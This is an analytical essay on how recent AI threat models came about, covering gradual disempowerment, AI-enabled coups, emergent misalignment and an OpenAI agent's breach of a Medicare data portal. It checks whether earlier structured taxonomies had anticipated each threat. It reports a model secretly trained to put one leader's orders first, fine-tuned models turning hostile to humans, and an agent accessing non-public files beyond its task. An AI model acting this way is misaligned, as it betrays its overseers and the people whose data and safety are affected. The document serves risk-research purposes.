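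Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies keep a register of the risks they identify, along with their assumptions, their methods and every later change. If the register also includes the threats a company rejected and its reasons, the company can work from a list of five while outsiders check the rest. Outsiders could then see whether the company had judged overreliance minor or had never thought of it.

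## Recent AI threat models and how they were found

Lists of risks seldom record how people came to think of them. Four threats that became prominent in 2025 and 2026 are recent enough that their origins can be traced: gradual disempowerment, AI-enabled coups, emergent misalignment, and an AI agent's breach of an Australian government data portal. Earlier structured work can also be checked to see whether it had already found them.

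### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. The paper begins by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, for example by voting. The other is that these systems need people. About 60% of American economic output pays for labour, governments rely mainly on their citizens' taxes, and even dictators need obedient soldiers. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments lose much of their reason to look after human interests.

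Using one system to correct another can weaken people's hold on the system that makes the correction. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. As in Critch and Russell's production web, competition can drive these changes even if nobody intends them.

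This threat came from expert argument, and most of its parts had already been published. Kulveit and colleagues list many predecessors. Bostrom warned in 2002 that evolutionary development could slowly erode humanity's core values. In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered a future where competition from AI makes basic necessities unaffordable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2019 of a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In 2024 Critch put the chance of human extinction in this kind of way at 50%. Kulveit and colleagues added a name and an explanation of why the economy, culture and the state might fail to correct each other.

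Their method is partly systematic, since they ask similar questions about each of the three systems and then ask how the systems affect one another. But they chose these three because they were enough to make the case. They mention law and research as other candidates and do not claim that their list is complete.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, found a related threat by a method that others could copy. He set aside three features of the best-known takeover stories (a single actor that dominates the world, change too fast for people to follow, and an AI with insatiable goals) and asked whether a catastrophe could still happen. He concluded that disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms could make each other worse until together they amounted to a catastrophe.

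### AI-enabled coups

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* how a small group could use AI to take over a country. The paper lists the most likely plotters as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. It gives three reasons why AI would help them: AI workers could be loyal to one leader, an AI could have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and a few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems.

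Suppose the head of an AI company secretly trains a model to put his orders first. The army tests the model, finds nothing wrong and uses it to run its drones. The drones would then follow his orders in a coup, which could otherwise fail because soldiers refused to take part.

The idea of AI-enabled coups also came from expert argument. Davidson had worked on how quickly AI might advance before he turned to coups, according to the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Parts of the argument were older. In 2020, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had listed permanent dictatorship as an example of existential catastrophe. Three months before the coup paper, Kulveit and colleagues had pointed out that automating police and armies removes the check of people refusing orders, and they cited 2018 work on autonomous military units. However, they mentioned coups mainly as something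 rulers fear, which restrains them. Davidson and colleagues treated the coup itself as the threat, with named plotters and specific ways to succeed.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned language models, or trained them further, on a small set of examples in which the model wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. Afterwards, the models also gave harmful advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code.

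A control experiment showed that the broader misbehaviour depended on the intention the examples implied, not just the code. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the misbehaviour disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

The team found the effect by accident while studying whether fine-tuned models can describe their own behaviour. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had given a partial warning in 2023, when they showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, or even on harmless ones, can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Betley's models went further and produced harmful ideas that nobody had asked for.

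Once the effect was known, researchers began to search more systematically. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect with other subjects, in models without safety training, and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. It traces the effect to internal patterns that correspond to badly behaved characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also supports this explanation. In its experiments, blocking such a pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding the pattern to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

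Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of these patterns in a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on instructions and responses with the same content reliably produced the effect, while training on the documents did not. A team that had listed "harmful text in the training data" as a threat could easily have tested the documents, seen little change and dismissed the threat. To catch it, the team would have needed to include the form of the text as a second dimension in its list.

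### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent gained access to public and non-public files. According to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), officials said the agent was working on a health research task at the time.

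The public learned of the breach in September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese called the direct effects minor. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) later reported on emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra too.

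The breach made this threat prominent, but the general idea was much older. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a goal as harmless as playing chess well could become dangerous by pursuing it relentlessly. The breach gave governments a real case of an agent causing harm during ordinary work. Discovering threats through events means that the harm comes first. It is also unreliable, because other people learn nothing until someone reports what happened.

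Two of the four threats came from expert argument, one from an unexpected experimental result, one from an event, and none from a structured procedure.

### A test of three earlier works

A structured work might still have described one of these threats before it became prominent. Three such works are suitable for checking this: Barrett and Baum's fault tree for superintelligence, Critch and Russell's questions about an AI's creators, and Kilian and colleagues' grid of 15 million possible futures.

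The check counts a threat as found only if the earlier work describes who or what causes the harm, how it happens and what the result is. It separately records whether the work had a category where the threat would fit. For Kilian and colleagues, the check covers the grid and the discussion that introduces it, but not the four scenarios they wrote afterwards. A threat marked as missed in that column may therefore still appear elsewhere in the paper.

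This is a demanding standard, but two of the works give reasons to apply it to them. Critch and Russell write that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, the call for participants in Kilian's survey, lists unexplored scenarios as a goal of the project. Barrett and Baum aimed to model only one kind of catastrophe, so what they missed counts less against them.

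| Threat | Fault tree for superintelligence (2016) | Grid of AI futures (2022) | Questions about the creators (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Missed, no category | Missed, had a category | **Found** |
| AI-enabled coups | Missed, no category | Missed, had a category | Missed, had a category |
| Emergent misalignment | Missed, had a category | Missed, had a category | Missed, category only if the harm were larger |
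| Medicare breach | Missed, no category | Missed, had a category | Missed, category only if the harm were larger |

Only one of the 12 checks counts as a find. In six of the 11 misses, the earlier work had a suitable category. In two, it had a category only for a larger version of the harm, and in the other three it had no suitable category. Several of these verdicts were close.

**Gradual disempowerment.** In Critch and Russell's "production web", competitive pressure drives companies to automate, and humans lose resources they need. Kulveit and colleagues write that this risk "matches ours", but they also cover culture and the state, while the production web is mainly about the economy. Another of Critch and Russell's stories partly fills this gap. Governments use an AI mediator to negotiate treaties, and the agreements become so complex that the governments can't manage foreign affairs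 without it. Finding this threat should be credited to Critch and Russell's paper more than to its tree, because the production web is older than the tree.

The grid has values for a slow transition, for many AI systems developing together and for "structural" risks that arise from society as a whole. Someone could have combined these into gradual disempowerment, but the grid doesn't include people losing their influence or the reasons they would. The fault tree includes a slow takeoff, which sounds similar but still ends with a superintelligence taking control. Barrett and Baum also assumed that losing control is not catastrophic in itself.

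**AI-enabled coups.** Barrett and Baum's fault tree comes closest to this threat model. Under "adversary failure", they mention a rogue member of the development team and a misguided governing body, either of whom might interfere with an AI's goals. This is close to giving an AI a secret loyalty, but in their tree the AI ends up with the power, whereas in a coup the plotters do.

A president's coup would fit Critch and Russell's category for harm by states, which includes civil war and law enforcement, and a coup by the head of a company would probably fit criminal weaponization, but they describe neither. Critch and Tsimerman later noted that the taxonomy has no variable for how many humans take part in causing a catastrophe. That number is central to the threat of coups, because AI could let a handful of people do what once required thousands.

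The grid's values include misuse and "centralized" AI, which a small group keeps in a protected programme. Kilian and colleagues asked people to rate centralized AI, and the ratings averaged 0.75 for impact and 0.38 for likelihood. Neither the misuse value nor the centralized value mentions taking over a government.

**Emergent misalignment.** Barrett and Baum report a warning that developers who rely on training might wrongly believe an AI's goals will stay safe outside its training environment. This is the right general worry, and their tree includes a mistaken theory of how training works as a cause of unsafe goals. But nothing on the tree suggests that training a model to write bad code could make it hostile to people.

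Critch and Russell give a related example in which developers want a tool that describes pictures but refuses to describe people, so they train it only on pictures without people. The tool may learn to describe people anyway, because what it has learned carries over to new cases. What spreads beyond the training data here is a skill, rather than a tendency to do harm as in Betley's experiment. The grid has values for AI systems that learn the wrong goals, but none for how training on a narrow task could teach those goals.

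**The Medicare breach.** The discussion that introduces the grid mentions agents that develop unexpected subgoals while completing a task. This covers the cause and a plausible mechanism, but the examples come from games, and none involves breaking into anything. The fault tree includes a superintelligence that escapes through a route its designers failed to anticipate, but the Medicare agent was not a superintelligence, and the result was far from a global catastrophe.

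The breach was also too small for Critch and Russell's tree, which includes only harm to a whole society. They do suggest that developers declare some parts of society off limits to an AI system. Such a rule could cover government computers, though they don't give that example.

If any two of the three elements were enough, the fault tree's version of a coup and the grid's version of the Medicare breach would also count, raising the total from one find to three.

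### How much four cases can show

Four threats are a very small sample. Even if structured procedures had found a quarter of all important new threats, four threats picked at random would include none found that way 32% of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

These four were also chosen because they became prominent, and some routes of discovery attract more attention than others. A breach of government data makes the news, as does a model that turns hostile after training on a coding task. If an engineer finds a threat while working through a long table and fixes it the same week, hardly anyone hears about it. The sample also leaves out every threat that nobody has noticed yet.

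The test is harder for a grid to pass than for an essay, because a grid's short labels can hardly explain a mechanism until someone writes a story for one of its combinations. There is also no matching test of expert lists from the same years. Experts had described gradual disempowerment by then, but they might have done just as badly on emergent misalignment.

### The case for structure

A supporter of systematic methods can object that these works hardly tested enumeration at all. Barrett and Baum did not go through the combinations in their tree, and nobody read the millions in Kilian's grid. A much smaller grid, properly used, could have contained both of the threats that experts argued for:

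| Who gains power | Suddenly | Gradually |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | The classic AI takeover | An AI that slowly gains influence |
| A few people | An AI-enabled coup | A company that outgrows its government |
| No particular person or AI | A chain of failures in automated systems | Gradual disempowerment |

Anyone who knew the classic takeover story in 2016 could have drawn this table in ten minutes by asking what happens if the pace or the winner changes, but the right rows and columns are easy to choose after seeing the answers. Bales's paper suggests a way to choose them without hindsight, by listing the assumptions in a familiar threat and dropping them one at a time.

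Structured work has also begun to include these threats. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used morphological analysis and expert consultation to write five scenarios for advanced AI, one of which involves companies consolidating power. They published the scenarios in July 2025, three months after the coup paper, so this was not an earlier discovery, and a powerful company is not the same as a coup. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* turns a published story of gradual disempowerment into a flowchart, in which people lose their jobs to AI and eventually can't afford to live. The flowchart depends on the story, but it makes it easier to see where a government could intervene, for instance by ensuring that people's basic needs are met.

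### The case for expert argument

Those who favour expert argument can reply that a cell in a table falls far short of a threat model. "No particular person or AI gains power, gradually" sounds harmless, or even desirable. It becomes alarming only when someone explains why elections, taxes and wages would stop protecting people. Kulveit and colleagues needed knowledge of economics and politics to explain this. A table of who gains power would also not have led anyone to emergent misalignment, because that depended on a fact about how language models learn that was unknown at the time.

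That last point also counts against experts, because Betley's team needed an experiment to learn this fact and discussion would not have settled it. The experts were also slow. More than 20 years passed between Bostrom's warning about the erosion of human values and the paper that made gradual disempowerment prominent.

Experts who write about the same threat can also share a blind spot. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises recent accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Progress might instead stall after AI has taken over much of the economy but before it can run the rest. Özcan and colleagues' scenarios include a plateau in AI's abilities, so a group working on gradual disempowerment could ask how such a plateau would change their own account.
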